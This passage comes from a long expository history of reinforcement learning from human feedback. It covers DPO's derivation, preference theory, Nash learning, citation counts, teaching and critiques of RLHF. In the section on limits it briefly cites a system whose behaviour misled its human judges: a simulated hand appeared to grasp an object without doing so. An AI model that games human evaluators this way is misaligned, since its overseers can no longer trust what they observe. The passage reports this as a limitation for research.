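Neither of the 2011 methods meets all four criteria. Akrour's robot could not prepare its next demonstration until the expert had ranked the last one, and the method of Cheng and colleagues has no reward model. The 2017 method meets all four. However, the criteria only set the scope of the survey, which explicitly counts training without a reward model as RLHF. Under that broad definition, the history starts in 2011 at the latest, but someone who treated the four criteria as the definition could reasonably start it with the company paper.

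Lambert and colleagues go back much further, to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to judge a choice by how good or bad its possible results are and how probable each one is. On this view, a 10 per cent chance of gaining 50 is worth as much as a certain gain of 5. Reinforcement learning applies the same principle when it increases a policy's average return.

They then trace ideas from several fields. In philosophy and economics, Jeremy Bentham argued that pleasures and pains could be weighed against each other, Frank Ramsey expressed such ideas quantitatively in 1931, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern connected preferences with numerical utility in the 1940s. The term "reward" came from psychologists' experiments on animal behaviour. Control theory contributed the Bellman equation in the 1950s, along with methods for finding the best way to run a physical system.

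Lambert and colleagues include conceptual links in their timeline as well as direct technical ones, and they do not suggest that OpenAI's researchers borrowed from Bentham. They use the timeline to find assumptions that RLHF may have inherited without anyone examining them. An engineer who wants a machine to use as little energy as possible has a stable goal and can measure success, but people's preferences change over time, possibly even while they label a long series of examples. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns the preferences of one individual, whereas a reward model usually combines the choices of many people.

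This history is useful for criticising reward models, but it reveals little about who influenced whom. Utility theory and the Bellman equation underlie reinforcement learning in general, including agents that receive no human feedback. For more recent steps, Lambert and colleagues cite the 2017 paper and the survey by Wirth and colleagues as early work on RLHF. They trace the branch on large language models to the 2018 research programme of Leike and colleagues, but the Heidelberg work on translation began two years earlier, with much smaller models.

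### How PbRL became RLHF

Christiano and colleagues still used the term preference-based reinforcement learning, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, but other researchers often cite their paper as the founding work of RLHF. The wording of OpenAI's paper titles changed from "human preferences" in 2017 and 2019 to "human feedback" in the 2020 paper on summarisation and the 2022 paper on InstructGPT.

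According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the term RLHF came later as an alternative to PbRL and at first meant the same thing, learning behaviour from relative feedback such as comparisons. They cite publications by Anthropic and OpenAI from 2021 and 2022 for the new term. But Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber had already used the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" in the abstract of their 2017 translation paper, and it appears in the title of a 2020 paper on translation and similar tasks. The feedback in the 2017 paper was simulated ratings, so the phrase already covered more than comparisons.

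The name is a plain description that several people could have arrived at separately, so the companies may not have taken it from translation research. But they did not invent it in 2021. They probably made it popular, along with the use of its abbreviation as the name of a field.

The meaning has since widened. The table below lists the types of feedback that Kaufmann and colleagues assign to each term, with an example of each.

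| Type of feedback | Example | PbRL | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons or rankings of behaviour | Choosing between two Atari clips | Yes | Yes |
| Preferences between actions | An annotator's symbols for chess moves | Yes | Yes |
| Praise, blame or ratings | Key presses in TAMER, stars on eBay | No | Yes |
| Corrections | A labeller's edits to an answer | No | Yes |
| Advice about actions | Telling a robot to turn left | No | Yes |
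| Implicit feedback | Clicks on search results | No | Yes |
| Natural language | A written criticism of an answer | No | Yes |

Kaufmann and colleagues present this as their reading of current usage, and others draw the distinction differently. People tend to associate RLHF with reward models and deep neural networks, and PbRL with older methods that learn a policy directly. The survey cites a 2020 paper by Jeon and colleagues that limits PbRL to direct policy learning. Wirth and colleagues had used the term more broadly in 2017, to include both the French work and the OpenAI–DeepMind method. Under the narrower definition, the French papers would not count as PbRL, because they learned a utility function.

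The changing boundaries also make the field harder to measure. A search for "RLHF" will miss papers that use the term "preference-based reinforcement learning" for the same technique, and will find many papers about types of feedback that the older groups never studied.

### Citation counts

If the success of ChatGPT had sent researchers back to the German work, citations of it should have risen sharply after 2022. OpenAlex, a free index of research publications, listed 120 citations of the 2012 paper by Fürnkranz and colleagues in April 2026:

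| Period | Average citations a year |
|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | 6.6 |
| 2018–2022 | 10.8 |
| 2023–2025 | 10.3 |

The rise came before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. It followed the 2017 paper, which cites Fürnkranz and colleagues, but machine learning research was growing quickly in those years anyway. The averages alone cannot separate the two causes.

The small drop after 2022 isn't evidence of a real decline. An average of 10.3 over three years is a total of 31, and if citations arrive independently, such a total would typically vary by five or six in either direction by chance alone. A doubling would have been easy to distinguish from that variation.

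The 2014 paper by Busa-Fekete and colleagues on racing policies had 32 citations in all. It received four each in 2023 and 2024, one or two more than its average of two or three in other years.

Such counts can be inaccurate because many papers on language models circulate as preprints, and an index may miss their references or fail to match different versions of the same paper. In the InstructGPT paper, for example, Ouyang and colleagues listed 50 of their 69 references as preprints, some of which also appeared at conferences, and the paper itself exists in two versions with different reference lists. Indexes handle such cases differently and cover different collections of theses, workshop papers and preprints, so counts from different indexes are not comparable.

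Researchers can also cite a different version of the work. Kaufmann and colleagues, for example, explain the origins of RLHF by citing the 2011 conference version of the paper by Fürnkranz and colleagues, and the 120 doesn't include citations to that version. Some of the recognition that came after ChatGPT may therefore be missing from the table.

Citation counts for the latest years are usually incomplete because indexes take time to add new publications. This could have lowered the figure for 2025, but it is unlikely to hide a surge. For the annual rate to have doubled after 2022, OpenAlex would have to be missing about 34 citations from 2023 to 2025, more than it had recorded for those years.

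Growth in the field has the opposite effect. If the number of papers on learning from human feedback tripled while citations of an older paper stayed level, the share of papers citing it would fall by two thirds. A steady citation count can therefore mean that the same small group of specialists still cites a paper while most newcomers never do.

Neither paper trains a reward model, so both also belong to the part of preference-based reinforcement learning furthest from the company method. Their citation counts do not show how often researchers cite Akrour or Wilson, whose work Christiano and colleagues followed more closely.

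### Why the older work goes uncited

Researchers usually cite the version of a method that they built on. For InstructGPT this was OpenAI's own work on summarisation, and just over half of the paper's references date from 2020 or later. A reader who wants the older history has to look in the 2017 paper's references. If later researchers cite InstructGPT in the same way, their readers will be another step away from the university papers. This habit explains the missing Bradley–Terry citation particularly well, because the formula is central to the reward model and the team credited the most recent work to use it.

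The change of name can't explain what Ouyang and colleagues left out, since Christiano and Leike knew the work under its old name. It could matter more for people who entered the field after ChatGPT and searched for the new term. But the 2017 paper became the standard reference for the method with neither "feedback" nor "RLHF" in its title, so an old name is a small obstacle for a work when well-known papers keep citing it.

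Technical distance better explains the level citation counts of the two German papers. Their methods rely on a simulator and many automatic comparisons, so someone fine-tuning a language model would find little to use directly. Distance explains the InstructGPT references less well, because the team cited the Atari work as the origin of its method even though an Atari game is also very different from a request for an advertisement.

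The InstructGPT paper's citations are therefore best explained by the habit of citing the closest predecessor and the decision to present the paper as alignment research. Both could have kept the older work out of the citations even if it had an influence, so its absence is weak evidence that it had none.

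## University theory and algorithms after InstructGPT

After InstructGPT, university researchers worked on simplifying the method and proving when it should succeed. The reinforcement learning stage was an obvious target because it involves several large models, requires generating new answers throughout training and is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a language model on the same comparisons without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. The Stanford team included Chelsea Finn, and Christiano and colleagues had cited her 2016 work on learning rewards from demonstrations.

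### How direct preference optimization works

DPO has the same goal as OpenAI's KL-penalised training, which is to maximise the average of

r − β log(π / π_ref)

where r is an answer's reward, π and π_ref are its probabilities under the trained model and the starting model, and β is the strength of the penalty. For any reward, the best policy is

π* = π_ref × exp(r / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref × exp(r / β) over every possible answer to the prompt. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

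The earlier melody example used this formula. The starting network gave note A a probability of 0.9 and note B 0.1, and the reward was 0 for A and 1 for B. If β is 1, Z is 0.9 + 0.1 × 2.718 = 1.172, so the best policy plays A with probability 0.768 and B with probability 0.232. Z is easy to calculate for two notes, but a language model can write so many different answers that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation.

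Rafailov and colleagues avoided Z by solving the formula for the reward:

r = β log(π* / π_ref) + β log Z

Adding β log Z, which is 0.159 here, recovers the original rewards of 0.841 + 0.159 = 1 for note B and −0.159 + 0.159 = 0 for note A. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Two answers to the same prompt have the same Z, so β log Z cancels, and the difference between the notes' rewards can be calculated without Z as 0.841 − (−0.159) = 1.

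The predicted chance that a person prefers the first of two answers is therefore

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)), where s = β log(π / π_ref)

Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss used for a conventional reward model, but the score s comes from the language model's own probabilities, so reducing the loss changes the policy directly.

The table shows the loss for one comparison when β is 0.1.

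| Preferred answer, compared with the starting model | Rejected answer, compared with the starting model | s₁ − s₂ | Predicted chance of the person's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | Equally likely | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 20 times as likely | One fifth as likely | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Half as likely | One 200th as likely | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

In the second row, the next update raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the other's. The strength of the update is proportional to 0.39, the chance the model assigned to the wrong choice. The third row has the same loss even though the preferred answer has become less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores.

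Researchers had learned policies from comparisons without a reward model before DPO. Wilson and colleagues did so in 2012 with short robot runs, and the Marburg and Darmstadt researchers ranked actions instead of scoring them. DPO introduced a loss that a large neural network can be trained on directly and that has the same goal as KL-penalised RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that earlier preference-based methods generally estimate a scoring function first. They cited the 2014 work of Busa-Fekete and colleagues as an example, but that work compared whole policies without a scoring function.

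### The first comparisons with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues first trained a version of GPT-2 to write positive continuations of film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, so the true reward was known. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO earned the most reward at every distance from the starting model. It also beat a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

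Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected at OpenAI. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summary to PPO's 58 per cent of the time, though they agreed with one another on only 65 per cent of these pairs. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 36 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for PPO.

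The third test used Anthropic's collection of 170,000 dialogues. DPO did about as well as generating 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. Rafailov and colleagues had no good PPO model to test against, because the public one they tried did no better than Pythia-2.8B, the language model they had started their own training from. The results showed that DPO could match PPO on short tasks and small models (up to 6 billion parameters), and that a university group could study the method with preference comparisons that companies had already paid for.

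### Dueling reinforcement learning

The derivation of DPO does not show how many comparisons a learner needs. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) had studied this question in *Dueling RL* shortly before InstructGPT, at Microsoft Research, the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and Stanford. They extended the dueling bandit from single choices to sequences of actions. In each round, the learner runs two policies and receives only the result of which trajectory won. Its regret is how far the two policies' average score falls below the best policy's.

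They assumed that a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of known features and that the Bradley–Terry formula describes the answers. The features can describe the whole trajectory, such as whether a robot picked up a part before delivering it. The French team's record of time spent in each state could not capture that order.

If the learner knows how actions change the environment, its total regret after T rounds grows roughly in proportion to d√T, where d is the number of features. The average regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. If the learner also has to learn how actions change the environment, the regret bound has further terms that grow with the number of states and actions.

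The algorithm keeps every policy that could still be the best and runs the two whose difference is most uncertain. This closely resembles query by disagreement, which Wilson and colleagues proposed in 2012, so the main advance was the proof. To decide which policies could still be best, the algorithm must compare each one with all the others, which is impossible for a large neural network. The result shows what can be learned from comparisons in principle, but the algorithm is not a practical way to train a language model.

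### Why a reward model needs pessimism

InstructGPT learned mainly from comparisons collected in advance. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), at Berkeley, analysed this case in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assumed that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed, known features, as if training adjusted only the last layer of the reward model.

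Under these assumptions, the usual way of fitting a reward model accurately estimates the kinds of differences that the comparisons cover. But a policy that maximises the estimated reward can still fail. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible answers in which such a policy falls short of the best reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are used to fit the reward model.

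The danger comes from answers that people have rarely compared. Suppose a reward model estimates answer A's score as 1.0, with a margin of error of 0.1, and answer C's as 1.5, with a margin of 2. A policy that maximises the estimate picks C. A pessimistic policy subtracts the margin first, which gives 0.9 for A and −0.5 for C, and picks A. In the problem with four answers, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows. The guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the best policy's behaviour well, because a pessimistic policy will not pick a good answer whose margin of error is very large.

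Zhu and colleagues saw the KL penalty in InstructGPT as a form of pessimism, since it keeps the model close to the kind of text the data cover. Their theory gave a reason for a penalty OpenAI was already using. The match is only approximate, because the penalty depends on the distance from the starting model, not on the reward model's uncertainty. It therefore does little to discourage an overrated answer that is already likely under the starting model, such as the repeated nitrogen atoms in Jaques and colleagues' molecule experiment.

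They also examined how InstructGPT used rankings. Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs and treated the pairs as separate comparisons. The alternative is to apply Luce's rule repeatedly, first to the choice of the best answer and then to each choice among those that remain. For three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

e² / (e² + e + 1) × e / (e + 1) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49

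Multiplying the probabilities of the three pairs treats choices from the same ranking as independent and gives 0.73 × 0.88 × 0.73 = 0.47. Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods converge to the true reward, but that using the whole ranking is more efficient with large amounts of data. Their results supported OpenAI's procedure but also suggested changing it to use the whole ranking.

### When comparisons are as good as rewards

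Wang, Liu and Jin proved at Princeton, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), that in many cases learning from comparisons does not require much more experience than learning from rewards, even though a comparison contains less information. They placed an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the people who compare trajectories. The interface supplies the trajectory rewards that the algorithm needs.

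1. It checks whether all the reward functions that fit the earlier answers roughly agree about this trajectory.
2. If they agree, it returns their estimate without asking anyone.
3. If they disagree, it asks for repeated comparisons between the new trajectory and one fixed reference trajectory.
4. It turns the share of wins into a reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, for example, winning 73 per cent of the time means a reward 1 higher than the reference.

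The learning algorithm then needs no more experience than it would with ordinary rewards. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward function is and how accurate the rewards must be, but not on how much experience the algorithm gathers. This supports the 2017 paper's main practical claim, that people need to judge only a small part of an agent's behaviour. The rule of asking only when the estimate is uncertain goes back at least to the Darmstadt grasping robot and the Cambridge telephone system.

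The theorem assumes that people's choices follow from a true reward, which belongs to a known family of functions, and that the algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards. It also requires a known formula for turning reward differences into choice probabilities, and the probability must keep rising as the difference grows. Wang and colleagues proved that without these last two conditions it can be impossible to identify the best policy, even with unlimited comparisons.

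An expert who never makes a mistake violates the last condition. Suppose one policy always produces a middling result, while another produces the best or the worst result with equal probability. Perfect answers reveal the order of the three results but not whether the middling one is nearly as good as the best or as bad as the worst, and the choice of policy depends on this. A real person's occasional errors provide this information, just as inconsistent answers let Thurstone measure distances. The Seaquest agent that never learned to surface had the same problem, because its simulated teacher made no errors.

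Later work has moved closer to the algorithms that companies use. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) analyses policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, and attributes RLHF's small need for human feedback to efficient reward learning. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a guarantee for learning from a fixed set of compared trajectories, a setting it describes as a simplified version of reward modelling in RLHF.

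### Preference cycles and Nash learning

Most of this theory assumes that every answer has a score, which rules out cycles. Kaufmann and colleagues call this a decisive disadvantage, because real preferences may contain cycles. A group's preferences may contain them even if each member's preferences are consistent.

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed a method without scores. This was mainly company research, since everyone on the paper except Côme Fiegel, of the French graduate school ENSAE, worked at Google DeepMind. One of them, Bilal Piot, had read a draft of the 2017 OpenAI–DeepMind paper. Unlike Ouyang and colleagues, Munos and colleagues cited Akrour, Cheng, Wilson and Busa-Fekete.

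Their preference model takes two answers at once and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer the first. The goal is the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all policies π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

The policy π* is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit an answer and the one people prefer wins, so no other policy can beat it more than half the time. During training towards π*, the current language model writes one answer and a mixture of the current and starting models writes another. The current model's reward is the predicted chance that people prefer its answer.

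Munos and colleagues illustrated the difference with three answers and three groups of people. Group 1 always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, group 2 prefers 1 to 3, and group 3 prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent between the answers in the other two pairs. The table applies the paper's formulas to two slightly different populations.

| Size of groups 1, 2 and 3 | Answer with the highest Bradley–Terry score | Nash probabilities of answers 1, 2 and 3 |
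|---|---|---|
| 30%, 35%, 35% | Answer 1 | 35%, 35%, 30% |
| 36%, 32%, 32% | Answer 2 | 32%, 32%, 36% |

In the first population, a policy that maximises the score always gives answer 1, although people prefer answer 2 to it 65 per cent of the time. A small change in the population makes the policy always give answer 2 instead, but hardly changes the Nash probabilities. The example exaggerates the contrast with RLHF in practice, because it leaves out the KL penalty. With nearly equal scores, a penalised policy would stay close to its starting probabilities and continue to give all three answers.

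Reward scores also depend on which answers people compared. In the earlier example, where A narrowly beats both B and C, and B almost always beats C, B scores highest if each pair is compared equally often. A would score highest if the data contained no comparisons with C. A preference model that takes both answers as input mostly avoids this problem. Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries, but they used an AI model, PaLM 2, as the judge, so the test does not show which summaries people would prefer.

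The solution, known in research on dueling bandits as the von Neumann winner, is much older than RLHF. Wang and colleagues trace it to work on voting from 1965. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the Princeton paper was the first to study this form of learning in RLHF, but Wang and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Chen and others with an earlier, computationally inefficient algorithm. The DeepMind work introduced a practical way to train language models towards this solution. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has since proved convergence for policies with adjustable parameters. It also found a possible instability in simple self-play and proposed a more stable algorithm.

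### Is reinforcement learning necessary?

If DPO and RLHF have the same goal, RLHF's separate reward model and reinforcement learning should be unnecessary. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, Cornell and the company Aurora Innovation, made this argument precise by proving that the two methods reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of scores and training finds the exact optimum. A reward model also cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from.

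Yet methods that generate new answers during training usually do better. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues trained language models on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons, using the DPO loss throughout. The offline version learned directly from the human comparisons. The online version first trained a reward model on the same comparisons. It then generated 25 summaries for each post, scored them with the reward model, and trained on the highest-scoring summary paired with the lowest-scoring one.

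The online version won clearly, with GPT-4o as the judge. Its lead in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points even when both versions were trained on only a fraction of the human data. The reward model could also improve a model that had already finished offline DPO on the same comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues then tested possible explanations for the lead. Nearly tripling the training set barely improved the results, so more generated data was not enough to explain it. The reward model's advantage also did not depend on varied training data, because the online step still helped when every summary in the comparisons came from a single model.

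The surviving explanation was that judging an answer can be simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to recognise a path that reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but a policy has to know the right direction in every square. DPO scores an answer by summing over its individual tokens, so it has to learn the harder task from the comparisons. A reward model learns the easier task first, and the online step then searches only for policies that score well under that simple model.

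If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. In one test, writing was made easier by using summaries of only two words, and the online step improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In another, summaries were judged by ROUGE-L, a version of the ROUGE score. Judging then requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The online step brought no improvement in that test.

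These experiments support training on new answers scored by a separate reward model, but they do not show that PPO is necessary, because both versions used the DPO loss. They also covered only summarisation, and GPT-4o supplied both the final judgements and the preference labels for the two-word summaries.

Other work has found problems with the claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent. Rafailov and colleagues' proof relies on the assumption that the language model can represent any policy, which a real network cannot do. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO then fits the closest reward its network can express, and that which reward is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data. As a result, DPO can reverse a preference or lower the average reward. The paper proposes adding adjustable variables to DPO to correct this. *Conditional Equivalence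 of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods reach different policies when an unstated condition of the original argument fails.

Using a fixed set of comparisons also slows learning. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that DPO learns much faster if each new batch of comparisons uses answers from the latest model, because better models produce more informative comparisons. But the proof assumes exact feedback, and a model trained by a biased judge will learn the judge's preferences instead of the intended ones. Daniel and colleagues warned of the underlying problem in their 2014 work on robots.

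The dispute is not entirely settled. *OffSeeker* (2026) argues for offline DPO in training research agents, where generating new attempts during training is expensive. For each task, an initial model produces several attempts, and another language model scores them. Pairing the two best with the two worst gives four comparisons per task, or about 21,000 in all. This avoids repeated rounds of generation but still relies on a separate judge and the model's own attempts, two main parts of the online method. *DDO-RM* (2026) instead starts with a reward model, citing a 2025 result by Shi and others that this can be statistically better when the reward is easier to estimate than the best policy. It warns that the result relies on simplified examples and does not prove that reward models are always better.

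Online preference optimisation is now a practical alternative to PPO and offline DPO. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes it as a bridge between the two, since it keeps DPO's comparisons but generates new answers as the model changes.

### What companies adopted

DPO, which made preference training easier, had the clearest effect on practice. Swamy and colleagues chose it for their experiments partly because of its "practical ubiquity", and by 2024 Hugging Face offered a ready-made tool for online DPO. But Swamy and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers of the most capable models still almost always trained a reward model and then used it for online reinforcement learning.

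For some tasks, developers can now do without both the reward model and the DPO loss. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes training in which the reward comes from a program that checks the answer, for example by running code. One common algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt and still applies a KL penalty. This training needs no human comparisons, but it works only where a program can check whether an answer is good, so tasks such as writing a poem still require some other source of judgement.

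Researchers have also returned to the problem of choosing which comparisons to collect. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies which pairs of answers to label for DPO-style training, as Wilson and colleagues had done for pairs of robot runs in 2012. Zhu and colleagues had suggested comparing answers whose differences the existing data cover poorly. InstructGPT's developers had collected comparisons without such a rule, so the older university work on active queries could still change how companies train language models.

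## How the method became a university subject

Rafailov and colleagues could test DPO at Stanford because OpenAI and Anthropic had published human comparisons that a university would have struggled to pay for. Volunteers also produced open data, such as the OpenAssistant Conversations collection that Kaufmann and colleagues cite. Small open models lowered the other main cost, which was training. Pythia-2.8B, the model used in DPO's dialogue test, has about one sixtieth as many parameters as the largest InstructGPT model.

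### Simulated labellers

Published comparisons cover only answers that already exist. A group that trains a new model still has to find out whether people prefer its answers, and online methods need new judgements throughout training. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a Stanford project, replaced human labellers with language models prompted to compare answers. These simulated labellers cost about one fiftieth as much as crowdworkers.

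To check that the results would carry over to people, the researchers also trained models on 10,000 human comparisons. The training methods ranked in nearly the same order as they had with simulated feedback. The researchers had made the simulated labellers inconsistent by varying the prompts and reversing some answers at random. Without this noise, the simulation did not reproduce the over-optimisation that appears with human labels.

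The matching rankings support using simulated labellers to choose between training methods. They are weaker evidence that a model trained this way has learned what people want, because the labellers were company language models with their own biases. Universities saved money on labelling but still depended on companies. Stability AI, a company, also helped the project with computing, and Open Philanthropy and the Tianqiao & Chrissy Chen Institute helped pay for data collection.

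### Counting the papers

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts topics in 80,814 papers from five major AI conferences. It extracts keywords from the papers' titles and author-supplied keyword lists, then merges different spellings of the same term. Its figures cover all reinforcement learning, including work without human feedback.

| | 2017 | 2025 | Growth |
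|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 2,445 | 19,800 | 8.1 times |
| Reinforcement learning papers | 138 | 1,202 | 8.7 times |
| Share of all papers | 5.6% | 6.1% | – |

The number of reinforcement learning papers grew only slightly faster than the conferences. Papers with a language-model keyword increased much more abruptly, from fewer than 340 a year through 2022 to 3,720 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that RLHF and research on reasoning helped reinforcement learning grow faster in 2024 and 2025, but their totals do not distinguish these causes from the general expansion.

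A search for "RLHF" in the programme of the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) returns four results, all workshop papers or talks. The deadline for main-conference papers was only about two months after the release of ChatGPT. The results also leave out *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, which appeared in that year's proceedings.

A year later, 12 of the 299 papers (4 per cent) accepted by COLM, a new conference on language models, had RLHF as a keyword, according to Paper Copilot's *COLM 2024 Venue Overview*. RLHF was one of the most common keywords, behind "evaluation" with 14 papers and several spellings of "large language model".

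*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) gives a much larger figure. It used Google Scholar searches to group papers on aligning language models into four categories: RLHF, DPO and related methods; conflicting objectives; disagreement between people; and ambiguous requests. The categories were fairly balanced in 2022, but by 2025 the first accounted for 82.9 per cent of the papers, although the other three had each grown three- to fourfold.

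This category is broad because it includes instruction tuning, which need not involve comparisons. Google Scholar also searches the full text of many papers, so a paper that mentions RLHF once may count as much as one devoted to it. The data for 2025 end in January. The counts are evidence of a large rise after ChatGPT, but none of them tracks RLHF alone from before 2022, so they don't show by what factor research on it grew.

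### From a reading group to a textbook

Stanford University offered a graduate course on learning from human preferences in 2023. Because the area was growing fast, students presented and discussed papers alongside the lectures and compiled the course notes. The 2024 course description adds that different subfields had independently reinvented methods, with few connections between them.

By autumn 2026 the course had a fixed syllabus, closed-book quizzes and oral exams. Stanford University's *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026) has 18 sessions, with one on RLHF and one on DPO. Students learn the Bradley–Terry model in the second session, six sessions before RLHF. Later sessions cover active queries for language models, dueling bandits, and assistance games, which developed from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The course treats RLHF as one application of a much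 older subject.

The accompanying textbook, Stanford University's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, includes schedules for ten-week and fifteen-week courses and suggests a shorter selection of chapters for a course on computing and society. Stanford's *Teaching Materials* provides slides and problem sets that other lecturers can adapt.

Lambert's online textbook concentrates instead on language models and the training that follows their initial training on text. It is more direct for readers who want to build a chatbot, while the Stanford book has more on how people choose. At the University of Massachusetts, Scott Niekum, a co-author of T-REX, taught *CS 690* (2024), a graduate course that combined preferences with demonstrations and other human feedback.

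### Old and new researchers at one workshop

In July 2023, the ICML workshop *The Many Facets of Preference-based Learning* aimed to bring together the communities that had studied preferences separately. Its topics ranged from search engines and robotics to marketing and voting theory. According to the call for papers, the core ideas behind recent advances had been "percolating through our communities for a long time".

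Of the five organisers (Saha, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues), three came from those communities. Aadirupa Saha had co-written *Dueling RL*, Róbert Busa-Fekete had worked on racing policies, and Viktor Bengs had co-written the Kaufmann survey. Joachims's talk, *Learning from Pairwise Preferences* (2023), went from search rankings to chatbots. Yue's talk, *Dueling Bandits for Online Preference Learning* (2023), was about the problem he had helped define in 2009.

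The roughly 40 papers also came from both sides. The team behind DPO presented one, as did Knox and Stone, who had developed TAMER 15 years earlier. Craig Boutilier, whose work with Viappiani gave APRIL its rule for choosing demonstrations, co-wrote another. None of the papers was by Akrour, Sebag, Fürnkranz or Wilson, all of whom Christiano and colleagues had credited in 2017. The workshop included much of the older field, especially its American and bandit research, but less of the work closest to the 2017 method.

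At NeurIPS, another major conference, the tutorial *Do You Prefer Learning with Preferences?* similarly encouraged researchers in bandits, games, econometrics and social choice to work together.

### What a preference between clips means

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), presented at the workshop, questioned a basic assumption of the 2017 method's reward model, that people choose between clips by the total reward earned in each. People may instead judge how good the decisions in each clip were.

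Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In clip A it takes three steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes three steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the usual model predicts that people will split evenly, though most would surely choose A. The advantage function can explain their choice by comparing each step with the best policy. A step towards the goal loses nothing, but a step away loses 2, because the robot wastes that step and needs another to undo it. Clip A therefore scores 0 and clip B scores −6.

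A network trained on such choices learns something closer to these advantages, which the algorithm then treats as rewards. The mistake is harmless here, because the robot still does best by going straight to the goal. It may even help, as in Enduro, where people rewarded progress towards passing a car. But it would be wrong to read the learned numbers as a record of what people value.

In 2024, ICML hosted a workshop for this kind of criticism, called Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment. Its organisers, who included Niekum and Saha, wrote that current approaches mostly relied on "highly questionable assumptions", for example that people are rational or all want the same things. The workshop returned in 2025.

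### A list of limits

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) surveyed the method's known problems in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Of the paper's 32 authors, 29 listed a university, and none listed OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. Three of them, Sadigh, Dragan and Bıyık, had helped build this kind of learning by developing active queries for robots.

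The survey sorts problems by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. It also separates problems that better practice could solve from fundamental ones that need a different method. Training and checks can reduce careless labelling, for instance, as OpenAI found with its summaries. Better supervision does not help if a task is too difficult for people to judge, or if the system's behaviour misleads them, as when the simulated hand only appeared to grasp an object.

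Casper and colleagues recommended combining RLHF with other safety methods and asking companies to disclose more about how they use it. One could object that several of these problems affect any system that learns from people. Imitation, for example, also fails when nobody can do the task well. This objection weakens the case for replacing RLHF with another form of human feedback, but not the case against relying on RLHF alone.

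Another fundamental limit is that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society. Nash learning partly addresses this, because it can handle preferences that no set of scores fits. But it still produces one policy for everybody, and people whose preferred answers lose most comparisons have little influence on it.

### Whose preferences the model learns

Research on this problem needs data that show who gave each judgement. The PRISM project, led from Oxford, recorded 1,500 people from 75 countries in conversations with 21 language models and linked their ratings to surveys of their backgrounds and views. It found that the choice of raters affects which model appears best, a question that InstructGPT's tests with new contractors had not settled.

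*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* counts PRISM among the few benchmarks that directly measure disagreement about values. It objects that such benchmarks mostly score the answer and do not test whether a model detects disagreement and responds suitably, for example by asking a question.

Even with representative data, someone has to decide how to combine conflicting preferences. Social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, offers several rules. One rule multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them:

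| Answer | Utility for person 1 | Utility for person 2 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
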